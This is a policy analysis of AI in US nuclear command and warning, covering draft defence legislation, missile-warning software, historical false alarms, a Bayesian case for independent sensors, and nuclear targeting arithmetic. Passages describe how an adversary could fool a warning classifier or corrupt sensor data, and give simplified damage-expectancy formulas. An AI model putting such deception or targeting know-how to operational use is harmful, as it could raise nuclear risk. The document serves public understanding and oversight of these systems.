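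Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress a report with a policy for adopting and governing such systems and a strategy for keeping "appropriate human decision-making". The act does not require the committee to discuss nuclear command, although that would be an obvious test of the strategy.

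The committee may not accomplish much. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. It could therefore meet as few as three or four times before the report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee in March 2026, but as of the end of June, no public document showed that the Pentagon had met the April 1 deadline for setting it up.

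Under section 1533, a team of Pentagon technology officials must write a common framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year, and systems used solely for research or testing are exempt.

This threshold is poorly suited to nuclear work. A chatbot that helps thousands of staff write emails would qualify, while a model that sorts missile warnings for a few dozen operators would not. Basumallik and colleagues note more generally that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, which should put a nuclear tool near the top. However, the act does not make clear whether the framework covers smaller systems, and the only fixed deadline for carrying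 out assessments applies to major systems.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, but a classified annex can give more details. Earlier acts required a briefing whenever the directive changes and annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons approved under it.

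Section 1061 would therefore require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees if it used a waiver to speed up a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own targets. It would not require notice about a program that assessed attacks or ranked war plans, because the directive covers only weapons. It also does not require an update if the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

### The Senate committee's bar

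The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The association calls the ban categorical and traces it to the 2023 bill.

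Most of the surrounding text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It would write into law the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add some detail the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses.

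The committee apparently wanted much more AI in the military and regarded the nuclear decision as an exception. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and the contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version the committee sent to the full Senate, includes a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed".

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the scope of the bar slightly less certain, because it puts the nuclear clause in the same sentence as a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that condition also applied to nuclear launch, AI could take part in the decision as long as enough human judgement went into it. The Arms Control Association's reading is more plausible, because a nuclear clause with that condition would add almost nothing to the rule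 for ordinary weapons.

The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Three of the senators who voted against it, Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, had introduced their own bills on military AI. But the committee's bill also authorised two new theatre-range nuclear weapons and hundreds of other things, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought of the AI text.

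### Gillibrand's ban on AI in targeting

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, dated June 2, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to launch or detonate one. The Senate committee did not include the ban on targeting in its own text.

The committee's reasons are not public, but one possible objection is that the ban is too broad. The bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That could include optimisation software that matches weapons to targets, even if programmers wrote every rule by hand. STRATCOM might then have to give up some ordinary planning tools.

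However, "selection of targets" could be quite narrow. The model in the earlier example counted mobile launchers but did not select any of them, although a planner might later target those same launchers. The bill leaves the Pentagon to decide when finding a target counts as selecting it.

The bill would also create a category of "high-consequence" AI, and its definition mentions any use relating to NC3. An official at under secretary level or above would have to approve such a system in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. Congress would normally receive notice 15 days before the military first used the system, but in extraordinary circumstances the notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards.

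For each approved use, the Pentagon would have to identify an accountable person with the training, authority and "practical ability" to stop the system. That person would also need access to the basis for the system's important outputs, as far as technically feasible. No other proposal described here goes as far in specifying what a human in the loop must know and be able to do. An officer who clicked "accept" after five seconds, without seeing the sensor data, might not meet these requirements.

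Section 3 of the draft requires high-level approval for AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch, but section 6 bans those uses outright. The ban would presumably prevail, but a final version should remove the overlap. It should also make clear whether every NC3 use needs approval, because the mandatory list covers only targeting and launch and leaves other nuclear uses to the secretary of defense.

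Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on June 8. According to MeriTalk, it would turn several existing Pentagon policies into law, including a ban on removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Both Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills went to the Armed Services Committee.

### Three cases

The Senate committee's wording is easiest to understand when applied to an AI that launches a weapon, one that recommends a launch and one that produces the warning.

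The ban would clearly apply to an AI that decided on its own to launch. It would apply even if the AI were only a backup for use after an attack had killed the president, since software would still be making the decision.

It is less clear whether the bar applies if the president gives the order and an AI carries it out, for example by sending the emergency action message and firing the missiles without a crew. A literal reader could say it does not, because a person has decided to initiate the launch. Another reader could argue that the crew's final step is also a decision to initiate. Such a system would go against the policy in Section 1638, and Gillibrand's bill would prohibit it because the bill refers to "execution".

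An AI that recommends a launch is the most difficult case. The bar more naturally means that AI may not make the decision, and a president who can reject the AI's advice is still making it, although one could say that a president who follows the advice has used AI for the decision. The rest of the draft supports the narrower reading. The committee wanted the military to use more AI, so it would probably have mentioned decision support explicitly if it had meant to ban it.

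The bar would almost certainly allow an AI to produce the warning, because an attack assessment describes what is happening and initiates nothing. A program that warns the president directly, as in the four-plumes example, would therefore be compatible with the bar, though not with the 2022 posture review.

| Case | Section 1638: policy in law | Senate committee's bar: proposal | Gillibrand's bill: proposal |
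|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides to launch | Contrary to policy | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI carries out the president's order without a crew | Contrary to policy | Unclear | Prohibited |
| AI recommends a launch | Not addressed | Probably allowed | Prohibited if it selects targets; otherwise allowed, perhaps only with approval |
| AI produces the warning | Allowed, according to Encode | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps only with approval |

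The Senate's bar would therefore have more legal force than the 2022 sentence but cover less. It would prevent a machine from deciding to start a nuclear war, which no US official has proposed, but would do little to stop a president from starting one because a machine gave them wrong information.

### The December compromise

The House took a lighter approach to autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures that identify the commanders responsible for using force. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. Negotiators then had to reconcile the two.

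The result, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, 2026. The text had no bill number on that date, so neither chamber had passed it and Trump could not have signed it. It meets Trump's request for defence spending but leaves out another $350 billion that the White House wanted, according to *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026).

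It is unconfirmed whether the nuclear bar survived the negotiations, and in what words, so for now it is best treated as a proposal. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies the compromise should help, because these statements normally list the provisions that negotiators changed or dropped. If the bar survived, it is worth checking whether it covers carrying out a launch as well as deciding on one, and whether the secretary of defense can waive it.

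## Is AI used to detect and assess a missile attack?

The United States relies mainly on conventional software to detect a missile attack. Public documents describe one machine-learning tool made for the warning satellites, which filters out false tracks. The Space Force planned to start using it in early 2025, but no public document seems to confirm that it did. Most other AI tools for the warning system are ones that officials want or have asked companies to build.

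The main safeguard against a false warning is dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree. AI could strengthen or weaken that safeguard, depending on where engineers put the AI.

### From the plume to the president's conference

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of US satellites, would probably detect it first. The military began deploying these satellites in 2011 to replace a series from the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some stay above a fixed point on the equator, while others follow long elliptical orbits that give a better view of the far north. Software on the ground picks out spots that are brighter than their background and joins the moving ones into a track. This is ordinary signal processing, although machine learning could help the software detect a faint plume against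 sunlit cloud.

The system must then classify the track, and most tracks are not missiles. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or roughly five real events a month. Operators dismiss these false alarms as routine stray tracks, and they are not warnings of nuclear war.

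The machine-learning filter is meant to separate real tracks from false ones. The idea won an internal Space Force competition in 2022, and the project had a budget of $5.4 million. The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, altitude and motion, with records of past events. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones. At that rate, operators would still have about 240 false tracks for every real one.

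The perfect score on real missiles does not establish how often the filter would miss one, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the proportion of real tracks matched daily operations, there would have been only about 80, and a filter that missed one real missile in every 100 would have had a 43% chance of catching them all. The developers may well have used more real tracks than that.

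It is also unclear whether the filter hides tracks or only labels them. Sodders describes it as reducing the false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show a doubtful object to the operator, who would decide. If the software hid a track, nobody could correct it, which would arguably conflict with the 2022 promise of a human in the loop.

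The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use in the SBIRS ground stations. Without an announcement that this happened, the evidence shows only that the filter reached the research level and that daily use was planned.

Next, the system predicts where the missile will land. Once the engine burns out, gravity determines most of a ballistic missile's path, so software can calculate the area of impact from the missile's position and velocity. Machine learning can do little to improve that calculation. It might help more with hypersonic glide vehicles, which can turn in flight, but no public evidence shows that a machine-learning model is in service for this purpose.

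Several minutes after launch, the missile rises above the horizon of a ground radar, which can confirm the track without relying on heat. Radar software also has to tell warheads from decoys and debris. The newest of these radars, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, entered service on December 4, 2025. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) reports that it has "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms" but doesn't specify whether any of them learned from data. Better pattern recognition could plausibly help tell warheads from decoys, but these are the only algorithms documented in use, and their type is unknown.

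The integrated tactical warning and attack assessment system (ITW/AA) merges the data from all these sensors into an attack assessment covering North America and US forces and allies elsewhere. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, that trigger an alert automatically. In the United States, an alert requires more than one sensor system. Command centres then review the data and inform senior leaders.

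Threshold rules of this kind are conventional automation. A learned model could weigh conflicting evidence, such as when a satellite reports ten missiles and a radar reports seven. No public document shows such a model in ITW/AA. The closest system is Pathfinder, NORAD's data-merging tool, but Mishra and Reiner do not establish that it feeds the attack assessment.

Saltini and colleagues nevertheless think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence about warning because the laboratories don't run the warning system. They also cite STRATCOM's statements about wanting AI, which are stronger evidence, but of plans to use AI rather than of a working tool.

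### New satellites and the software behind them

The warning system is changing quickly, so even if it does not use AI today, it could by 2030. The Space Force is replacing SBIRS with Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), which will have satellites above the equator and over the poles. It also plans many smaller satellites in low and medium orbits. These will be closer to the missiles, which should help them track missiles that have stopped burning and are much harder to detect by heat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 budget request for missile warning and tracking from space included $3.5 billion in ordinary funding and assumed another $9.4 billion from a separate law.

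More satellites produce more data and more false tracks. Stengel told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. This is probably the best practical argument for using machine learning in missile warning, because the Space Force can't add operators every time it launches another batch of satellites.

The natural place for any such software is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system that will process data from old and new satellites. A squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's new data-processing software on September 23, 2025. Space Operations Command (2025) described the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated", but did not mention AI. This description is therefore good evidence that automation is in daily use, but almost no evidence about machine learning.

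Work on the system is divided among several companies. Space Systems Command (2025), the Space Force's buying arm, awarded SciTec $259 million in April 2025 to improve FORGE's data processing. In a separate award, it gave BAE Systems $151 million to develop software that controls the satellites. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Peraton will compete for or share up to $244.2 million of work on ground stations that relay data from the old and new satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). FORGE's modular design makes it easier to add a learned model later without rebuilding the rest. It may also make such a change harder for outsiders to notice, since an update to one module would not need a new programme with its own name and budget.

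In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, made a more explicit request for AI. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) asked companies for software that combines radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into one account of space and missile threats. The software must show a result within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must also give a confidence score, explain its reasoning and record where the data came from.

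The request allows for alerts that go to an analyst, alerts that a person only supervises, and fully automated workflows. It does not mention nuclear warning or ITW/AA. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as a tool for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Proposals were due on September 24, so research has at most just begun. If the Pentagon later connected the finished tool to nuclear warning, the fully automated option would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise.

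### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the US missile shield that the Trump administration is developing, is the programme most likely to bring AI into missile tracking on a large scale. It would connect sensors on land, at sea and in space to interceptors, some of them in orbit. Its stated purposes include defence against decapitation strikes, which aim to kill a country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026).

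Officials have openly stated that they aim to use AI. Space Systems Command says that new tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter fast, manoeuvring weapons. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders expect AI to have a key role in command and control.

The command software has gone further and reached the trial level. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes two large tests of software and the links between sensors and weapons, including one in New Mexico in June 2026. A group of nine companies is guiding the network's development. Officials did not disclose whether the tests used machine learning or how well the software performed. Further tests depend on fiscal 2027 funding that was still uncertain in August.

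General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as a threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that Guetlein did not say who changes the level of automation or on what evidence. They also ask what would happen if a track looked like both a launch and a piece of debris, or if an adversary learned what triggers more automation.

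Their suggested model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off public warnings within seconds under rules that people wrote in advance. That works well for sirens because a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. A mistaken interceptor launch would be more serious, though usually far less so than a mistaken nuclear launch. It can therefore make sense to let software fire an interceptor on evidence that would be much too weak for a nuclear decision.

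Missile defence and nuclear warning share some sensors. If Golden Dome's software combined data from these sensors into one picture, the Pentagon might want to send the same picture to ITW/AA, since it would be faster and more complete than what NORAD has now. A model tuned to catch every possible target for an interceptor would then also influence the warning the president receives. No public document shows a plan to do this.

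### What stopped three earlier false alarms

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded that the alarm was false.

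On June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's equipment sent other command posts messages that normally reported zero missiles, but a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had put in the wrong digits. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The sensors showed no missiles. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

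On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile and then four more, apparently because sunlight had reflected off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he was not sure. The system's computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov did not trust the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet radars later detected no missiles.

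The American failures arose in the computers and communications equipment that handled data after it left the sensors, where a single fault could look like a whole attack. The officers caught them because they could contact the sensor sites by another route. In the Soviet case the sensor itself was wrong, so rechecking its data would have helped less. Radar could help, and so could Petrov's judgement about what a real attack would look like.

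That judgement has limits too, because a decapitation strike might begin with only a few missiles, and an officer who dismissed every small attack would miss it. But a model that compares plumes with past launches would not reproduce Petrov's reasoning unless its designers had given it information about the political situation and an adversary's likely plans. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that detecting a launch is easier for AI than working out whether it is a genuine threat.

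### How much a second sensor is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows why the independence of the sensors matters so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. If the sensor raises an alarm, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

Let p be the daily chance of an attack, d the chance that the sensor detects one, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule gives:

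P(attack given an alarm) = (p × d) ÷ [(p × d) + ((1 − p) × f)]

With these numbers, the chance that an alarm is real is about 9%. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

An alarm can be confirmed with a second, equally good sensor that works by different physics. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the chance that both detect an attack is d × d, and the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is f × f, or 1 in 10 billion. When both raise an alarm, the probability that the attack is real rises to about 99.99%.

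Suppose next that both sensors feed one fusion model, and that on 1 day in a million the model wrongly reports an attack confirmed by both. The false-alarm rate is now roughly f × f plus 1 in a million. The probability that a reported attack is real falls to about 50%, even though the sensors are as good as before.

| Illustrative case | Real attacks reported in a billion days | False reports in a billion days | Chance that a report is real |
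|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 998 | 0.1 | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, one fusion model | 998 | About 1,000 | 50% |

The model in this example is ten times less likely than either sensor to cause a false alarm, yet it causes nearly all the false reports that remain. To get back to 99%, engineers would have to make it fail no more than about once in 100 million days. They could not show this by running it and waiting, because they would need about three million days without a failure, or more than 8,000 years, just to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million days.

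Conventional systems have the same problem. The test data of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980 were shared failures in such systems, and they caused three false alarms in seven months, so 1 day in a million seems optimistic. A learned model would make such failures harder to predict and trace.

Two sensors can also lose their independence without sharing a fusion model. If one company trained both the satellite's classifier and the radar's on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation could cause both to make the same error. To stay independent, sensors therefore need separate training data and software as well as separate hardware. Officers also need a way to see each sensor's own data without going through the model, as they could in 1979.

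The starting probability matters as well. If officers believed during a crisis that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, one alarm from one sensor would raise their estimate to 99%. That figure assumes the false-alarm rate stays the same. But a crisis could bring more missile tests, more jamming and hurried software changes, which might produce more false alarms when people were most ready to believe them.

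### Learning about an attack that has never happened

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so there is no real data from such an attack. There is much more data on launches in general, from missile tests, satellite launches and the many missiles fired in regional wars. According to *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a US crew tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles when Iran attacked Israel in October 2024.

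Developers can use these data to train a model to distinguish a missile from a sunlit cloud. The data are less useful for training it to distinguish a nuclear attack on the United States from a test, an accident or a conventional strike, because every example of such an attack would have to be invented. The Northrop filter makes the easier distinction, but it still needs updating. Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers must add new foreign weapons to its training as they appear.

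Simulations can fill some of the gap. In its request, DIU favours companies that can generate synthetic data for current and future threats and test their models against representative cases. Engineers could simulate hundreds of missiles, jammed radars and blinded satellites, which they can't arrange in real life. But simulated missiles behave as the simulation's designers expect. If the designers assumed that a new missile's engine would burn for three minutes and it burned for two, the model might score well in every test and then misread the real missile. More simulations built on the same assumption would not reveal the error.

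An adversary also has a reason to attack in a way the designers didn't expect. The strangest false alarms are as rare as attacks, and an engineer who had never heard of the reflections that caused one in 1983 might not think to simulate them.

The 1979 alarm illustrates another hazard, which is that simulated attack data could reach the live system. Training and testing require simulations that look as real as possible, and the more realistic they are, the more damage they could do there. Developers who retrain a model regularly would handle such data much more often than NORAD's staff did in 1979, so they would need to keep the training and testing systems strictly separate from the live one.

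### How someone could deceive the system

An attacker might try to fake a launch or hide a real one. For example, if an attacker learned which combinations of speed, altitude and motion the feature-based filter classifies as false, it might design a missile or choose a flight path to match. This would be difficult because physics limits how a long-range missile can fly, and a radar might detect the missile anyway. The risk would be greater if the same model were also used to assess the radar's data.

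Faking a large attack with real heat sources would be very hard. Corrupting the data on its way through the network might be easier, and could affect many tracks at once. A nuclear rival would usually have little reason to make the United States think it was under attack, but a terrorist group or a third country might. A rival could instead try to cause so many false alarms that operators stop trusting a sensor before a real strike.

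Military officials know about the problem. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said in a March 2025 panel discussion that AI is only as good as its data. Neuman concluded that a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data could make it impossible to know whether the output is right. This is a good reason to involve a human, but the human might not notice the error. A person who sees only the model's output has no more access to the uncorrupted data than the model does, and people also tend to accept a machine's output.

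### Could AI catch the mistakes instead?

The main reply to these worries is Agahi's argument that AI could make false alarms less common. A model could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. It could also monitor the sensors and flag unusual readings that suggest a fault. Since technical failures caused several past false alarms, catching faults might be more valuable than detecting launches faster.

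In the made-up example, a filter that removed 80% of one sensor's false alarms and none of its real ones would raise the chance that an alarm meant an attack from 9% to about 33%. That is a large improvement, but an independent sensor provides a much larger one. The estimate also assumes that a filter can work as well on serious false alarms as on the routine false tracks in the Space Force's trial, which nobody has shown publicly.

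Past false alarms only partly support this reply. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the sensors' own reports could have flagged the errors of 1979 and 1980 almost at once, but simple rules would have been enough for this, without machine learning. Ordinary error-checking codes could also have caught the faulty chip's messages. The 1983 reflections are a better case for AI, because learned models do well at tasks like recognising an odd pattern of light. A model would still have needed examples of similar reflections, or at least enough normal data to recognise that something was unusual.

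A monitor can also mistake a real attack for a sensor fault. This would be most likely if the attack began with jamming or strikes on satellites, because jammed or damaged sensors produce the odd readings that the monitor is designed to detect. Engineers could reduce the danger by letting the monitor mark a track as doubtful but not remove it from the operator's screen.

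## Is AI used in nuclear targeting and war planning?

Admiral Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, says AI already helps the command with route and equipment planning. He has not said that AI chooses nuclear targets. The software that matches warheads to targets is much older than today's machine learning. Machine learning is more likely to be used earlier in the process, when analysts search satellite images for potential targets. The Pentagon was already testing a tool for part of that work in 2018.

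### How a nuclear plan is made

A plan starts with guidance from the president, which is usually broad. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes how officials then make it more specific. The secretary of defense turns it into military objectives and constraints, such as kinds of facility that planners must not strike. The Joint Staff assigns forces and sets out when and why a commander should choose each attack option. STRATCOM then writes the plan, OPLAN 8010-12, which is a family of strike options against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

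President Biden's 2024 guidance committed the United States to counterforce, which means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than cities or industry. Image-recognition software can help find these weapons, many of which are hidden or mobile. It would be much less useful for a strategy that threatened only fixed targets, such as cities and factories.

Intelligence analysts identify possible targets, and the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of how vulnerable each one is. STRATCOM maintains a separate list, the National Target Base, from which planners select and group targets for individual strikes. Analysts could use machine learning to search images for new silos or compare photographs of the same base over several months. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government, said in 2017 that it had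 used AI to analyse 12 million images. This is good evidence that AI is used in imagery analysis generally, but it doesn't show that any of the results entered the National Target Base.

Planners next choose a weapon, an aim point and a height of burst. They need two measurements for this. The radius of damage is the distance at which the target has a 50% chance of suffering the required damage. The circular error probable is the radius of a circle in which at least half the weapons should land. A simplified formula, which assumes that the weapon destroys everything inside the radius of damage and nothing outside it, gives the probability of damage:

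Probability of damage = 1 − 0.5^((radius of damage ÷ circular error probable)²)

Suppose a warhead can destroy a bunker from 300 metres away, and half of such warheads land within 200 metres of the aim point. The probability of damage is then about 79%. But the missile must also survive until launch, work properly and get through any defences, so planners multiply four probabilities to get the damage expectancy:

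Damage expectancy = launch survival × arrival × reliability × probability of damage

With made-up values of 95%, 90% and 85% for the first three, the damage expectancy is about 57%. A second weapon would raise it to about 82% if the two failed independently. This is why planners may aim more than one weapon at a target, sometimes from different delivery systems.

STRATCOM sponsors PDCALC, a computer code that does the actual calculations. These are fairly simple arithmetic once the inputs are known, so machine learning would add little. It could be more useful for predicting consequences such as fires and fallout, where a model trained on slow physics simulations might give approximate answers in seconds. Planners could then compare many more yields and heights of burst.

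Planners then set timing and routes, because one nuclear explosion can disable another warhead nearby, a problem they call fratricide, and bombers may need tankers and safe routes past air defences. STRATCOM plans all this down to the individual sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020). The finished strike plans become options of different sizes for the president.

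### Optimisation and machine learning

Much of this work is optimisation, the search for the best arrangement under rules that people have written. Ten weapons can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways, and a real plan could involve hundreds of each, which is far too many combinations to compare by hand. An optimiser can find a good match, and a planner can then check that every missile can reach its target and that no two warheads arrive too close together.

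A machine-learning model would more likely supply the optimiser's inputs. For example, it might estimate from simulated flights that a bomber has a 90% chance of getting past a particular group of radars. There is no comparable way to check that figure, especially if nobody has flown the route in wartime. The optimiser would still use the figure as given, and the resulting plan would look just like one based on better evidence.

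### Changing the plan in a crisis

Planners prepare most options in advance, when they have time for detailed analysis. Adaptive planning is for what they could not foresee, such as a target that has moved or was previously unknown. During the Cold War, STRATCOM's predecessor worked from one large plan that was hard to revise. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of targets disappeared from the list, and STRATCOM had to build a plan it could update faster, which it called a "living" plan.

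The US military pursued adaptive nuclear planning with conventional software years before the current wave of AI. *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)* describes a modernisation approved in 2004 that was meant to support it. The work was difficult even without machine learning. In 2007, after a STRATCOM exercise, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged one release of ISPAN's collaboration software neither effective nor suitable, but found that the release it tested of the main planning system performed adequately.

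Newell reports in *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software* that ISPAN consisted of 17 applications from five contractors, which engineers could not properly test together without real classified data. Developers of a machine-learning tool would face the same problem in training as well as testing, because both would require realistic data.

The Air Force has since merged ISPAN's two main parts with four other programmes to form the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES). It requested $75.2 million for SMPES in fiscal 2026, up from $69.4 million the year before. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a commercial summary of the budget papers, describes tools for adaptive planning at fixed and mobile command posts, tracking the readiness of nuclear forces and analysing how well they would survive. The summary does not mention AI,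 but this is only weak evidence that SMPES has none, because budget summaries often leave out the techniques programmers use.

Saltini and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that would combine new intelligence with the existing target list, rank targets by threat and importance, and recommend moving a weapon from one target to another. It might also prepare the technical details of the strike. Targeting officers would review the changes before anyone carried them out, and images taken after a strike would help update the list. They infer much of this from public sources, and the closest working examples they give are from the conventional war in Ukraine and Israel's conventional military operations.

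The best evidence of AI in STRATCOM's planning comes from an interview with Correll and General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves troops and equipment around the world. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports that both commands increasingly use AI and machine learning to plan routes and manage equipment. TRANSCOM also uses AI to predict how weather and sea conditions will affect movements. Reed said AI lets TRANSCOM give Correll options sooner, so Correll can develop STRATCOM's options faster.

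The commanders describe daily use of AI to get aircraft, fuel and supplies to the right place. Planning where tankers go can affect which bomber strikes are possible, but it is very different from choosing the targets. STRATCOM also has conventional missions as well as nuclear ones. For nuclear capabilities, Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about technology and to keep a human in the loop "for decision-making".

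### The search for mobile launchers

Missiles carried on trucks are among the hardest targets for nuclear planners because they can hide in a tunnel or forest, drive out, fire and leave. Stewart (2018), in *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, reported for Reuters that the US military had several classified programmes using AI to find such launchers and spot preparations for a launch. One included a pilot project on North Korea. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple one programme's budget, to $83 million, and budget documents showed plans to extend the programme to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups.

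The military was already testing an early prototype for tracking mobile launchers. It searched for patterns and anomalies in data held on the intelligence agencies' commercial cloud service, including data from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage. Stewart relied partly on anonymous officials, but the budget documents are strong evidence that the research existed, though they don't show how well the prototype worked.

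The officials' stated purpose was defensive, at least in part. With earlier warning, the government could try diplomacy, prepare to intercept the missile or destroy it before launch. A conventional weapon could destroy the missile, so the programme does not prove that AI is used in nuclear targeting. However, the same missile locations would be just as useful for planning nuclear strikes under a counterforce strategy, which targets an adversary's nuclear forces.

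General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, told Stewart that AI "could force you onto that ladder" of escalation if the Pentagon did not build in safeguards. Other experts worried more about deception, and thought it very likely that China and Russia would learn to hide missiles from the software. MIT students had already fooled a Google image classifier into identifying a plastic turtle as a rifle. William Roberts, who led NGA's work on AI, said commercial systems could be good if they were half right, but that his agency "can't be wrong".

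Some officials expected parts of the system to be viable in the early 2020s. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, argues that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict launches and identify what to strike beforehand. The Pentagon calls operations before a launch "left of launch", and they include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. The article presents the killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 as a demonstration of what AI-supported intelligence can do and warns that the same methods are coming to the nuclear arsenal.

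That critic's argument does not confirm that the 2018 prototype entered service. Success in Iran is also limited evidence about a war with Russia or China, because finding a group of leaders in one country is a different task from finding nearly every mobile launcher in a much larger one, where a single missed launcher could destroy a city. The evidence from 2018 indicates that the launcher search had reached trials.

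### One launcher, from image to plan

A satellite might photograph a region with a million vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. If software flags 90% of the launchers but also one in every thousand of the other vehicles, such as fuel trucks and cranes, analysts would receive about 1,045 flagged images, only 45 of which show launchers.

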